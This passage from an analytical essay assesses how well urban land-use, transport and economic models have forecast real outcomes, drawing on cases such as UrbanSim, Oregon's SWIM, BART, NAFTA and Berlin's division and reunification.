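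By then, almost the whole forecast period had passed for some of the cities, which gave the teams a rare chance to test several models against the same real outcome. But they mainly used the newer data to improve their calibrations and base forecasts, which left less evidence for a test. Webster and Paulley leave the results of the second phase to companion papers.

### Eighty-one runs of one model

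Pradhan and Kockelman (2002), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Land Use-Transport Models*, tested how much the inputs matter by running UrbanSim 81 times for Eugene-Springfield, with each simulation starting in 1980. They gave four inputs three values each and ran every combination. Population and jobs grew at the default rate, half of it or one and a half times it. The share of households and jobs free to move each year was 10%, 20% or 30%. The other two inputs were the coefficients on accessibility in the location formulas and in the land price formula, each set at its estimate and at about one standard error above and below it.

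The table gives some of their results. Each figure shows how many standard deviations an output changes when the input rises by one standard deviation.

| Input | Output | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Miles driven | 0.995 | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Share free to move | Share of developed space in use | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| Accessibility in location formulas | Miles driven | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
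| Accessibility in price formula | Land prices | 0.673 | 0.454 | 0.552 |

Errors in the growth rate accumulate, so their effect grows every year. A region of 100,000 households that grows by 2% a year has about 135,000 after 15 years, compared with 116,000 at 1% and 156,000 at 3%. An error in the share of households that consider moving each year mostly affects how fast the city adjusts. In the two-zone example with unlimited housing, zone B has 595 households after five years if the share is 10% and 692 if it is 30%. After 15 years the figures are 683 and 730, so the gap has shrunk from 97 households to 47.

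Pradhan and Kockelman conclude that only inputs with a cumulative effect matter much in the long run. An exception in their own figures is the coefficient in the price formula, which affected land prices nearly as much in 1995 as in 1985. The ranking of inputs also depends on the ranges they chose, which were wide for growth (50 per cent either way) and modest for coefficients (one standard error). Faster growth lowered land prices in their runs, a strange result that they trace to the price formula, in which better access to jobs seems to reduce the value of land.

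Pradhan and Kockelman compared the predictions with what happened, and for all six outputs they checked, the observed figure for 1994 lay outside the predicted range. Residents drove 195,283 miles, while the predictions ran from 175,304 to 179,551. The share of developed space in use was 59%, while the predictions ran from 86% to 98%. They call most of the errors very small, and apart from the 60% error in the use of space, the errors were between 4% and 13%. But varying the inputs did not produce a range wide enough to include the observed figures, so most of the error must have come from something that all 81 runs shared, such as the model's equations or its starting data.

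### Bayesian melding

Bayesian melding, the method behind the forecast of Seattle without its viaduct, accounts for this shared error by measuring how far off the model has been in the past. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s and applied it to a model of the bowhead whale population. *Assessing uncertainty in urban simulations using Bayesian melding* (Sevcíková, Raftery and Waddell, 2007) extended it to city models that simulate choices by random draw. The method has five steps.

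1. Describe each uncertain input by a probability distribution, called a *prior*, and draw several sets of inputs from these distributions. For an estimated coefficient, the prior is a bell curve centred on the estimate and as wide as its standard error.
2. Run the model with each set, from the starting year to an intermediate year for which real counts exist.
3. Give each run a weight according to how well it matches those counts.
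4. Continue each run to the forecast year.
5. Put a bell curve around each run's forecast, as wide as that run's errors in the intermediate year, and add up the curves in proportion to the weights.

Suppose there are n zones. Write y₁ to yₙ for the real counts in the intermediate year, mᵢ₁ to mᵢₙ for the counts in run i, and fᵢₖ for that run's final forecast for zone k. Leaving out two refinements, a correction for average bias and an allowance for errors that grow with time, the calculation is

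σᵢ² = [(y₁ − mᵢ₁)² + (y₂ − mᵢ₂)² + … + (yₙ − mᵢₙ)²] / n

wᵢ = c / σᵢⁿ

forecast for zone k = w₁ × N(f₁ₖ, σ₁²) + w₂ × N(f₂ₖ, σ₂²) + …

Here σᵢ is the typical error of run i, N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, and c is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. The weight is proportional to the probability of seeing the real counts if run i were right apart from normal errors of size σᵢ.

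For example, a modeller might be unsure of the commuting coefficient for a region with four zones. The modeller could start three runs in 2000 and check them against counts for 2010.

| Run | Commuting coefficient | Typical error in 2010 | Weight | Forecast for one zone in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 60 households | 16% | 680 households |
| 2 | −0.1 | 40 | 79% | 700 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 80 | 5% | 730 |

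Run 1's error is one and a half times as large as run 2's, so run 2 gets about five times the weight (1.5⁴). The weighted average forecast is 698 households, and the 95% interval runs from about 600 to 790. The three forecasts span only 680 to 730, and nearly all of the interval's extra width comes from the errors the model made in 2010.

The weights become extreme when there are many zones, because the formula treats every zone as separate evidence, although neighbouring zones tend to be wrong together. With 295 zones, a run whose typical error is 1% larger than another's gets about a nineteenth of the other's weight, so the forecast can rest on one or two runs. Wang and Kockelman (2018), in *A Comparison of Methods for Anticipating and Understanding Uncertainty of Outputs*, found that four of the 16 runs received about 90% of the weight even in a toy example with four roads. They warn that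 the full method takes several hundred runs and needs real counts of every output for the intermediate year.

Sevcíková and colleagues tested the method on Eugene-Springfield. They started the model in 1980, weighted the runs using the 1994 household counts in 295 zones, and forecast the counts for 2000. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the real count in about 90% of zones. The intervals from melding were well calibrated, while those from repeating the model with fixed inputs were too narrow. Changing the inputs or the random draws accounted for little of the uncertainty.

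This is a fair test, because the counts for 2000 weren't used to set the weights. However, it spans only six years in one region, and good coverage doesn't imply good forecasts. The range around a no-change forecast, based on that forecast's past errors, might have contained the true values just as often.

### Ranges in an official forecast

The Puget Sound Regional Council, which plans for four counties around Seattle, began publishing such ranges in 2013. In *Assessing and integrating uncertainty into land-use forecasting*, Ševčíková, Simonson and Jensen (2015) believe it was the first regional planning agency to do so in an official land-use forecast. Their simulation took so long that they ran it only once, which left no weights to calculate. The published range is that forecast plus or minus the model's errors in 2010, widened for each later year. They chose 80% intervals because these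 are easy to explain, with one chance in ten that the true figure is below the range and one in ten that it is above.

For the area around North Bend and Snoqualmie, the 2040 forecast was 7,725 households, with a range of 6,717 to 8,803, and 12,490 jobs, with a range of 9,918 to 15,358. The range for jobs is proportionally wider, which fits the historical tests, where models usually placed jobs less accurately than households.

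The planners also used the ranges to handle objections. They were more likely to accept a local expert's figure if it lay inside the range. If it lay outside, they looked for errors in the inputs or the model. In North Bend and Snoqualmie they raised the number of jobs for 2030 from 7,401 to 9,334, the top of the range, apparently going as far as it allowed.

The council's later study, *Land use uncertainty in transportation forecast* (Ševčíková and Nichols, 2021), ran UrbanSim ten times under existing zoning and ten times with double the permitted density within a mile of light rail stations. The runs started in 2014 and forecast 2040, and the study weighted them using household counts for 2018. A travel model then calculated how far people would drive.

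In a zone called Renton Industrial, driving per person was more than 50% higher in the highest run under the new zoning than in the lowest run under existing zoning, but another pair of runs showed almost no change. The medians differed by 14%. Driving per person fell in most zones with a station, and Ševčíková and Nichols call these decreases statistically significant. But their test shows only that the two sets of simulated runs differ on average, and with enough runs almost any difference would be significant.

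Both Seattle studies held the regional totals of households and jobs fixed, so their ranges leave out uncertainty in the input that had the largest lasting effect in the 81 runs. The household range for North Bend and Snoqualmie extends about 13% either side of the forecast. If the region attracted 10% fewer households than expected, that alone would take a typical zone most of the way to the bottom of such a range, and the forecasts for nearly every zone would be too high. Sacramento's planners overestimated their region's households by 8% within nine years, so an error of 10% over three decades is quite possible.

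The ranges also take future zoning and transport as given, and they are based on the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones. The errors between 2014 and 2018 don't reflect any event like the switch to home working, and they don't measure how well the model predicts the effects of a policy. A model that gave too little weight to living near a station could closely match the 2018 household counts and still underestimate the effect of doubling the density there.

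### Do models rank policies better than they predict quantities?

Modellers often reply to evidence of large errors by saying that planners need only the order of the options. Rodier recommended using Sacramento's model in this way. The argument relies on errors cancelling, and how far they cancel depends on how closely they are related. Suppose that a forecast of travel time has a standard error of σ under either policy, and that the two errors have a correlation of r. Then

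standard error of the difference = σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

If each forecast's error has a standard deviation σ of 10 minutes and the two errors are uncorrelated, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 14 minutes, larger than for either forecast alone. It falls to 4.5 minutes if the correlation r is 0.9, and to 1.4 minutes if r is 0.99. The claim about ranking is therefore true only if r is high. Nobody can measure r directly, since at most one of the two policies is ever carried out.

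A mistake in the model or its inputs probably affects two options similarly when they are alike. Two routes for the same railway, for example, depend on the same coefficients and the same population forecast. A road and a rent subsidy have less in common, so a mistake can change which one attracts more people. In the two-zone example, households will pay $20 a month for each minute off their commute, so a road that saves ten minutes is worth $200 a month to them and attracts more people to zone B than a rent subsidy of $150 a month. If the true coefficient on commuting is half as large, the road is worth only $100 a month and the subsidy attracts more. In Toronto, the cost coefficients changed far more than the time coefficients, which suggests that this kind of mistake is common.

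Correction factors can also change how a model ranks policies. According to *An Integrated Pipeline Architecture for Modeling Urban Land Use, Travel Demand* (2018), too many of them can "handcuff" the model and make it insensitive to policy changes. If the correction factors hide the effect of travel time but not the effect of price, a toll will look better than a railway regardless of their real merits.

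The ISGLUTI results are the best evidence for the claim, since models with very different equations usually agreed on the direction of a policy's effect. But planners also need to know the size of the effect, and the models disagreed about that. For example, a railway and a bus scheme may both draw jobs to the centre, but if the railway costs five times as much, a planner needs to know how large each effect is to choose between them. Webster and Paulley also report that some effects eventually reversed as people adapted, so the best policy after five years may not be the best after twenty.

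Even within one model, the ranking of stations can be uncertain, and a list ordered by median forecasts would hide this. In the Seattle study, the median forecast was that denser zoning would add about 2,500 more boardings at Bellevue's transit centre than at the next station, Main Street, but Ševčíková and Nichols calculated a 22% chance that Main Street would gain more.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Disagreement, which is also common among models of AI and the economy, at least shows users that something is uncertain. In every ISGLUTI model that covered the question, moving large numbers of homes and jobs barely changed the share of trips made by public transport. Webster and Paulley found this surprising and wondered whether the models underestimated how hard it is for buses and trains to serve a spread-out city.

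Only two of the nine models included walking, although many of the new passengers attracted by cheaper public transport used to walk. Suppose that free buses would attract 1,000 extra trips a day, 600 of them from people who now walk, and that a parking charge would remove 700 car trips. A model without walking would count nearly all of the 1,000 trips as former car trips, so it would rank free buses first for reducing traffic. In reality, free buses would remove only 400 car trips, fewer than the parking charge. Adding more models without walking would only make the wrong answer look more certain, but a survey asking bus passengers how they used to travel would reveal the mistake.

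## Does more detail make an integrated model better?

When a model leaves out something important, such as walking, the obvious remedy is to add it. Modellers have done this since the 1960s, and the most detailed models now simulate every person in a region. Douglass Lee, an American planning scholar, argued in 1973 that the models were already too big.

### Lee's seven faults

In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", Lee concluded that large urban models had met none of the goals set for them. For each purpose, he thought there was either a cheaper way to get more information or a more useful question. Other critics had similar complaints. *Problems in Urban Modeling* (DeLeon, 1973) reviewed a book by Garry Brewer that criticised the models built for San Francisco and Pittsburgh under a federal renewal programme. Land-use modelling in the United States nearly stopped in the 1970s, and Miller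 thinks the field took decades to recover.

*The case for microsimulation frameworks for integrated urban models* (Miller, 2018) responds to the seven faults Lee listed by defending microsimulation, which simulates people, households and firms one by one.

| Fault | Meaning | Miller's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | Trying to explain too much at once | Partial models miss feedback between systems |
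| Grossness | Relying on totals too coarse to guide decisions | Microsimulation can represent small places and individual households |
| Hungriness | Needing enormous amounts of data | Other approaches need about as much, and data are now easier to get |
| Wrongheadedness | Behaving differently from how the builders claim | Microsimulation models choices at the level where people make them |
| Complicatedness | Being too complex for the builders to understand | Simple rules for individuals can replace complex formulas for groups |
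| Mechanicalness | Letting the computer's way of calculating shape the results | Same as for wrongheadedness |
| Expensiveness | Costing too much | The cost is tiny beside the billions spent on transport |

Benenson (2012), in *The Revival of Urban Modeling*, replaces wrongheadedness with "tuningness", or adjusting a model until its output looks reasonable. K-factors and shadow prices can make output look reasonable in this way, which makes a wrongheaded model harder to spot.

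Fixing some of these faults can make others worse. Smaller zones and more types of household reduce grossness, but they usually need more data and money, and they make the model harder to understand. Miller's case depends on microsimulation avoiding this trade-off.

In 1994 Lee repeated his complaint that the models lacked sound theory. Miller accepts that this is still a serious concern, and that microsimulation can't settle it, because it is a way of organising a calculation and not a theory of how people behave. *Forty years after Lee's Requiem*, a 2014 commentary, still asked in its subtitle whether the field had got beyond the seven sins.

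### What simulating individuals adds

The economist Guy Orcutt proposed microsimulation in the late 1950s, but early city modellers lacked the data and computing power to simulate a whole region this way. They worked with large groups of households and jobs instead. In the 1980s they began to divide the groups by age and income, and a few, including Michael Wegener in Dortmund, simulated individual households.

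The best argument for detail is that averages can give the wrong answer when people differ. In the two-zone example with unlimited housing, suppose that half of the 1,000 households work at home and don't care about the commute, while the other half have a commuting coefficient of −0.2. The average coefficient is still −0.1. If a road cuts the commute from B from 30 minutes to 20, a model that uses the average puts 731 households in B, and a model with both groups puts 690 there. If the road cuts the commute to 10 minutes, the figures are 881 and 741. The average model's error is larger for the bigger improvement because it wrongly includes a response from the home workers. It also doesn't show that only the commuters benefit, which a council deciding who should pay for the road would want to know.

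This example needs only two groups instead of 1,000 individuals. Simulating individuals becomes the better choice when many characteristics matter at once. Five levels of income, four household sizes, three levels of car ownership and four age bands make 240 types of household, or 240,000 groups in a region with 1,000 zones. Adding ten occupations raises that to 2.4 million groups, which is more than the number of households in most regions, so most of the groups would be empty. A list of individual households would need only one more column, for occupation. Miller argues for this reason that microsimulation can need less computing than a model with groups.

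A list can also hold each household's history, so the model can represent a family that stays for years in a home that no longer suits it. Modellers can follow one simulated family and see why it moved, which makes mistakes easier to find. In Miller's experience, this kind of model was easier to explain to senior city officials and helped to win their confidence, although officials can be confident in a model that is wrong.

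I am less persuaded by Miller's argument that a good model should sometimes surprise its users, for example by predicting that a run-down neighbourhood will become fashionable when nobody programmed that to happen. A surprising result may be a discovery or a bug, and it is harder to tell which when the model has more parts. The falling land prices in the 81 runs of UrbanSim were also surprising, but they came from a suspect formula.

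### ILUMASS

The most ambitious attempt at full detail was ILUMASS, which the German government funded from 2002 to 2006. According to *Multi-level urban models* (Spiekermann and Wegener, 2018), it simulated 2.6 million people in 1.2 million households, and 80,000 firms, on a map of 209,000 100-metre squares. Separate parts simulated daily travel, the decisions of households and firms, and noise and pollution. A run covering 30 years took three to five days.

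The teams made good progress on the separate parts but never got them to work together properly. Each part was its own program and passed its results to the others in files. The connecting software never worked as it should, data exchange was slow, and the travel simulation took far too long. According to Wagner and Wegener (2012), in *Urban Land Use, Transport and Environment Models*, the project never got as far as using the full system to simulate policies, as it had planned to.

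After the project ended, the modellers replaced the detailed travel simulation with a model of aggregate traffic flows and simplified the environmental part. This "little" ILUMASS simulated all 30 years in 90 minutes, about 50 to 80 times faster than the full version.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the smaller version was as accurate as the full one would have been, but it worked, and its users could run it many times. The full version failed partly also because of its software engineering, and better-designed programs on faster computers might avoid that problem. However, Spiekermann and Wegener wrote in 2018 that no full microsimulation of land use, transport and environment was yet in practical use.

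### Random variation

Speed matters because random draws in a microsimulation can hide a small effect unless modellers average many runs. Suppose ten households are each choosing between two blocks, and a new bus route raises the chance of choosing the first block from 50% to 52%. The route brings that block 0.2 extra households on average, but the number choosing it varies by about 1.6 from run to run. To detect the effect reliably, a modeller needs roughly 500 runs with the route and 500 without it. On one machine, those 1,000 runs would take 11 years at four days each, or two months at 90 minutes each.

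The problem disappears for a large district. If 10,000 households are choosing, the route brings about 200 more of them, while the count varies by only about 50, so one run of each kind is usually enough. (Modellers can also reduce the number of runs by using the same random draws with and without the route, as long as the two simulations stay in step.)

Microsimulations are least reliable at the scale of streets and blocks, yet that fine scale is one of the main reasons for building them. Miller acknowledges that modellers rarely run these models enough times to see the range of results, and that beyond some point extra detail adds more "noise than signal". One shortcut is to simulate a tenth of the population, but he doubts that a tenth of a housing market gives the right prices.

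Spiekermann and Wegener, who place themselves among the sceptics, recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each question. They linked three models. The first forecasts the economies of 1,321 European regions, and its results for Dortmund feed a second model of 246 zones in and around the city. The third spreads the zone results over about 200,000 squares to calculate noise and air pollution. Such small squares make sense for noise, which changes from one street to the next, but forecasting a region's growth doesn't require that much detail. However, the third model only divides up the zone forecasts, so its maps look more precise than the forecasts behind them.

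They also argue that detail loses value when conditions change a lot, for example if energy becomes scarce. Preferences estimated in good times may then mislead, while limits on people's time and money still apply. That seems right. Their suggestion to rely more on expert judgement and less on statistical calibration is riskier, because the experts also formed their sense of what is plausible in good times.

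### Oregon's statewide model

Oregon's Department of Transportation (Oregon DOT) has used integrated models for a quarter of a century, which makes it one of the best counterexamples to Lee. Donnelly, Upton and Knudson (2018) recount the history in *Oregon's Transportation and Land Use Model Integration Program*. Two of the three worked for the department, and they are frank about what went wrong. The programme began in the late 1990s, partly because the state wanted to know how its limits on urban growth affected land use and travel. It cost $9.1 million, of which slightly less than a third went on building the models and a larger share on data.

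The first statewide model used TRANUS, which models groups rather than individuals. Its most important use came after engineers found a design flaw that could crack several dozen bridges, and repairs would cost far more than the department had. The modellers proposed considering how the repairs would affect jobs and access to towns, and tested different orders of repair. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the simulated solution halved the cost and avoided 90% of the economic losses expected if the state did nothing. It also prioritised the communities most at risk of being cut off over the busiest highways. The state approved a $4.3 billion programme.

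Oregon DOT's *Statewide Integrated Model* calls this study a defining accomplishment, and the study used the simpler of the two generations of model. The $9.1 million spent on both generations is about 0.2% of the cost of the bridge programme, which supports Miller's answer on expense but not the case for simulating individuals.

The second model, SWIM, simulates individual travellers and trucks but uses groups to decide where industries locate. Its designers had meant to simulate firms individually too, but gave up because they couldn't get enough data on how firms behave and change. Miller's claim that microsimulation needs no more data than other approaches therefore did not hold in this case. The designers also ran into what they called a "parameter storm", in which parameters that looked simple on their own interacted in ways nobody fully understood. Some parameter choices didn't affect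 the fit in the base year but changed how the model behaved over time.

The team tried to run the model over past years and compare its results with what happened, but the old data on land and prices were missing or too poor. Donnelly and colleagues write that this did not reduce confidence in the results, but it should at least have stopped confidence from growing. The team instead tested the model on five imagined futures, including the collapse of a motorway bridge. These tests show whether the model's responses look reasonable, but not whether they are right.

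Oregon DOT still uses SWIM. Its *Applications* list, which runs from 2001 to January 2026, includes studies of earthquake damage, tolls and a proposed freeway through the east of the state. Modelling suggested that the freeway would not draw growth away from the crowded Willamette Valley. Two other studies estimated the economic losses from decaying roads. The 2014 study put the potential loss at 100,000 jobs and $94 billion of state output, and the 2017 study at up to 120,000 jobs and $605 billion. The studies compared different budgets and may have covered different periods, but the dollar figures seem to need caution because they differ sixfold while the job figures are similar. The department says the 2017 study provided crucial information when the legislature passed a transport funding law that year.

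Many of the recent entries are more routine. Staff use SWIM to estimate traffic growth on a rural highway, the cost of a detour or the goods that trucks carry over a particular road, often because no other model covers the area. Most of the major studies have involved freight, where detail has been useful. SWIM distinguishes 41 kinds of commodity, so it can estimate which goods a closed road would delay.

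Donnelly and colleagues attribute the programme's survival mainly to people. Two managers kept it going throughout, their superiors controlled the money and defended the programme, and a panel of outside experts stayed for most of its life. Staff started from officials' questions and turned away projects that didn't suit the model. Those questions changed faster than the team could rebuild the model, from land use in 1998 to climate change and fuel prices in 2010 and self-driving vehicles in 2017. The team gradually switched to building the simplest version that could work, then improving it in steps of 4 to 12 weeks.

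Lee was therefore wrong to expect so little of large models, but Oregon's experience supports much of his advice about building them. Extra detail is worth having when a coarser model would average away a difference that decides the answer, such as that between home workers and commuters, and modellers have data on that difference. There is little evidence that more detail is better as a general rule. Neither Miller nor Spiekermann and Wegener cite a test that compared a detailed model's and a simple model's results for the same city with what happened. The closest is the test of LUISA, whose forecasts of population in 100-metre squares were often worse than assuming that nobody had moved.

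## Have structural economic models predicted the effects of something new?

The main argument for structural models is that they can forecast the effects of something new, for which there are no past trends to extend. Economists have checked this in a few cases where a forecast came before the event or where they could compare the model with later data.

### A forecast for BART

Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of trips to work. The economist Daniel McFadden had been adapting the logit formula to travel and wanted to test it on a new kind of transport, so his team surveyed commuters before BART opened and again in 1975. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that the team forecast 6.3% and that the actual share was 6.2%.

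The official forecast was loosely based on a gravity model, with what McFadden calls "a dollop of BART boosterism" added. A gravity model predicts travel between two zones from their size and the travel time between them. McFadden's team instead modelled how individuals choose to travel. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) describes one version of this model, which Kenneth Train fitted to 771 commuters who, before BART, could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. Their choices showed how much they disliked each part of a journey. For example, a minute of walking put them off about 2.7 times as much as a minute on a bus.

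A trip on BART has the same parts, namely a fare, a walk, a wait and some time on board, so the modellers could calculate its utility before it had any passengers. Suppose that BART would save a commuter 30 minutes a day on board compared with the bus but add 10 minutes of walking. With Train's coefficients,

V for BART − V for the bus = 30 × 0.0259 − 10 × 0.0689 = 0.09

so this commuter is about 9% more likely to choose BART than the bus. Comfort, safety and anything else without a variable needed an assumption. Train assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus, and that driving to BART was like driving to a bus.

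He then predicted the choices of a sample of commuters surveyed after BART had opened:

| Journey to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Share a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, driving to the station | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |

The predicted shares for BART add up to 12.3%, but the actual share was 6.8%. The prediction was closer to the official forecast than to the outcome, and only slightly more accurate than predicting that nobody would use BART.

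McFadden's figures probably differ because they leave out people who walked to the station. The percentages imply a sample of about 635 commuters, of whom only four walked to BART. The other 39 BART passengers make up 6.2% of the remaining 631. Train's prediction also came much closer to what people did when he removed the option of walking to BART, but nobody would have known to remove it before the trains were running. With only 39 passengers in the sample, the actual share is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so a match to within a tenth of a point was partly luck.

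McFadden writes that his team was "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of driving or taking a bus to the station. It also expected too many people to keep using buses.

Train traced part of the problem to the data. The walking times came from a planned network for 1980 that had more bus lines than existed in 1975, so buses seemed closer to people's homes than they were. Another part was something about walking to BART that the model had no variable for. People did not seem to mind the walk, the wait or the ride any more than they did for a bus, yet they chose to walk to BART much less often.

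The formula itself is also a source of error, because it assumes that a new option draws the same proportion of users from every existing option. Suppose that 50 of 100 commuters drive and 50 take the bus, and that a rail service identical to the bus opens. The formula gives each option about 33 commuters, so about 17 drivers switch, but the rail service would actually take nearly all its passengers from the bus. Train tried two models without this flaw. They overpredicted total use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the flaw explains only part of the error.

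### What the NAFTA models missed

The North American Free Trade Agreement, or NAFTA, began to remove tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. Several teams had already forecast its effects with general equilibrium models, which balance supply and demand across whole economies as RELU-TRAN does across a city. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* examined the work of four teams. The models predicted welfare gains worth 2% to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and nothing for Canada.

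Nobody can observe what Mexico's welfare would have been without NAFTA, but governments record trade. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared three of the most prominent models with those records. They "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade and missed much of the difference between industries. Timothy Kehoe later extended the comparison to 2009, in a talk published as *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*. For Mexico's imports from its two partners, measured relative to Mexican GDP, some of the results were:

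| Industry | Growth predicted by Horacio Sobarzo's model | Actual growth, 1989–2009 | Growth predicted by Kehoe's later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −3% | 219% | 116% |
| Textiles | −1% | 131% | 176% |
| Non-electrical machinery | 21% | 116% | 77% |
| Metal products | 10% | 95% | 91% |
| Wood | 12% | 3% | 66% |
| Petroleum | −7% | −71% | 68% |

Across all 21 industries, the correlation between Sobarzo's predictions and the outcome was −0.12, so the predictions were no better than chance at identifying which industries would face the most new competition.

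Kehoe traces the failure to the way these models treat imports. They assume buyers see each country's version of a product as different, and that a given fall in its price raises purchases by a fixed percentage. If the elasticity is 4, removing a 10% tariff raises imports by 46%, ignoring any further effects. Imports of $10,000 become $14,600, and a product that Mexico doesn't import at all stays at zero.

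After trade agreements, the fastest growth tends to come from products that countries had traded little or not at all. Canada sold Mexico 1,855 kinds of product, and 1,326 of them together made up only 10% of those sales. Kehoe's later rule leaves out tariffs and predicts an industry's growth from the share of its trade made up of these little-traded products. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual growth, although its prediction for petroleum was badly wrong.

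Kehoe devised the rule after seeing what had happened, so it is not a forecast, and it has no theory from which to calculate welfare. It also seems better at explaining which industries grew than why the models underestimated total growth. Kehoe cites his research with Kim Ruhl, which attributed only 10% of the growth in trade between NAFTA countries to little-traded goods. He still thinks such models can do well, and gives their predictions for Spain's entry into the European Union as an example.

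### Separating a policy from everything else

Mexico also went through a currency crisis in the years Kehoe studied, and China became a major exporter. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024) argue in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* that comparing predicted with actual changes confuses whether the model gets the effect of the policy right with whether it can forecast everything else that happened, which its builders never tried to do.

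Their test covers only the effect of the policy. They subtract the predicted effect from the actual change in each product's price. If the prediction is right, this should leave the effect of everything else, which should be unrelated to the tariffs as long as governments chose them for reasons unrelated to those other influences. Suppose a model predicts that a 10% tariff will raise prices by 10%, and prices then rise by an average of 13% for taxed products and 3% for the rest. The remainder averages 3% for both groups, so the model passes, however much individual prices vary. If the prices of taxed products had risen by only 8%, the remainder would be −2% for taxed products and 3% for the rest, and the model would fail.

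Adão and colleagues applied the test to Pablo Fajgelbaum and others' model of the tariffs that the United States and its trading partners imposed on each other from 2018. In that model, the tariffs cost the United States $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. The model's predictions for 24,193 changes in import prices, export prices and tariff revenue up to early 2019 had a correlation of only 0.04 with the actual changes. The model would look useless by Kehoe's measure, but it passed the new test comfortably, with a p-value of about 0.5.

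The low correlation means that tariffs caused very little of the variation in prices over those months. It doesn't show whether the predicted effect was right. In their simulations, the correlation sometimes rose as the model became more wrong. This happened because they introduced error by making the true effect of tariffs larger than the model assumed, and a larger effect causes more of the variation in prices.

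But passing the test is also weak evidence. The estimated average error in the model's welfare prediction is 0.15% of GDP, with a standard error of 0.23, so the data are consistent with errors from about −0.3% to +0.6%. Adão and colleagues call the estimate small, and it is small relative to GDP, but it is nearly four times the predicted loss. The test therefore can't show whether the tariffs made the country slightly poorer or slightly richer. It does have some power, since it rejected several versions of the model with different elasticities. When applied separately to import prices, export prices and tariff revenue, it also rejected some of the original model's predictions.

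Other events may therefore explain some of the mismatch Kehoe found in Mexico's trade. They explain the surge in little-traded products less convincingly, because Kehoe and Ruhl found the same pattern across 1,900 pairs of countries.

### Berlin divided and reunited

The division of Berlin after the Second World War was a much larger shock than any tariff, and its effects are easier to pick out. The city's pre-war centre ended up in East Berlin. Adjacent parts of West Berlin lost access to most of the nearby jobs, workers and customers, and regained it after the Wall fell in 1989. *The Economics of Density* (Ahlfeldt, Redding and colleagues, 2015) builds a quantitative spatial model of thousands of city blocks and compares it with data for 1936, 1986 and 2006. The table shows the change in floor space prices in West Berlin blocks within 500 metres of the old centre, relative to blocks more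 than three kilometres away.

| | Division, 1936–1986 | Reunification, 1986–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | −55% | +49% |
| Model in which only commuting changes | −34% | −1% |
| Model that adds gains from being near other people and firms | −57% | +44% |
| The same, with parameters estimated from division alone | | +48% |

The comparison is strong evidence against the model in which only commuting changes. The fuller model's close fit is less impressive, because Ahlfeldt and colleagues chose its parameters to leave as little unexplained change as possible at each distance from the old centre, which nearly forces it to match the figures in the first row.

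The last row is a better test, since it uses what people did during division to predict what they would do after reunification. But the modellers still gave the model 2006 values for Berlin's total population and for the underlying attractiveness of each block in East Berlin. When they used East Berlin's attractiveness in 1936 instead, the predicted rise was 219%. In 1989 nobody knew how far East Berlin would recover, so a forecaster with the right equations and parameters could still have been wrong by a factor of four or five.

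The commuting part of the model worked without such help. Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimated from a 2008 survey that each extra minute of travel reduces the number of commuters between two districts by about 7%. The same figure approximately reproduced West Berliners' commuting times in the 1980s, and had some success with commutes in the 1930s, when most commuting was by public transport. This agrees with the evidence from Toronto that people's sensitivity to travel time is fairly stable over decades.

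### Fitting the present too closely

Many quantitative spatial models give every pair of home and workplace its own commuting cost, chosen so that the model matches today's flows exactly. *Spatial Economics for Granular Settings* (Dingel and Tintelnot, 2020) tested this method on New York City, which has 2.5 million commuters but 4.6 million pairs of census tracts (areas of about 4,000 people). Of these pairs, 85% have no commuters, and more than half of the rest have only one.

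With so few people in each pair, a model that matches the data exactly also matches chance variation. Suppose an office has 100 workers, who could equally well live in any of 200 similar neighbourhoods. By chance, one neighbourhood has two of them and many have none. The office then doubles its staff. A model fitted exactly to the original flows predicts two more workers from the neighbourhood that had two, and none from those that had none. But on average each neighbourhood should now have one. If most of the original staff have also left, the neighbourhood with two will probably lose a worker while those with none gain, the opposite of the prediction.

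Dingel and Tintelnot found this in practice. They studied 83 census tracts where employment jumped between 2010 and 2012, often because a large employer arrived or expanded, as when the jeweller Tiffany moved its headquarters. They entered the number of jobs each tract gained into two versions of the same model and used each to predict where the additional workers would live. One version matched the 2010 commuting flows exactly, and the other based commuting costs only on travel times by public transport.

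The version based on travel times had smaller squared errors than the exactly fitted version in 80 of the 83 cases. In the typical case, when the travel-time version predicted ten more commuters from a neighbourhood, about ten more appeared. When the exactly fitted version predicted ten more, the neighbourhood typically gained about three fewer commuters than one where it predicted no change.

Some of this may be because the Census Bureau alters small commuting flows to protect privacy. But Dingel and Tintelnot got the same negative relationship in simulations where the model was correct and the only difficulty was New York's limited number of commuters. Averaging three years of data improved the exactly fitted version, but it still did worse in 74 of the 83 cases. When they divided the city into 195 larger neighbourhoods, the two versions did about equally well.

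The simple version also makes mistakes. In 2010, 827 people who lived in one tract beside Columbia University worked at the university, but the model predicted only 70 because it had no way to represent a university that houses its own staff. The exact fit would be the better method if unmeasured links like this were common enough, but in New York they evidently weren't.

The result matters beyond New York, because Dingel and Tintelnot list more than half a dozen studies that use the same method, including the study of London's steam railways. Whether each has this problem depends on how many people its data include for each pair of places.

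### What the successes have in common

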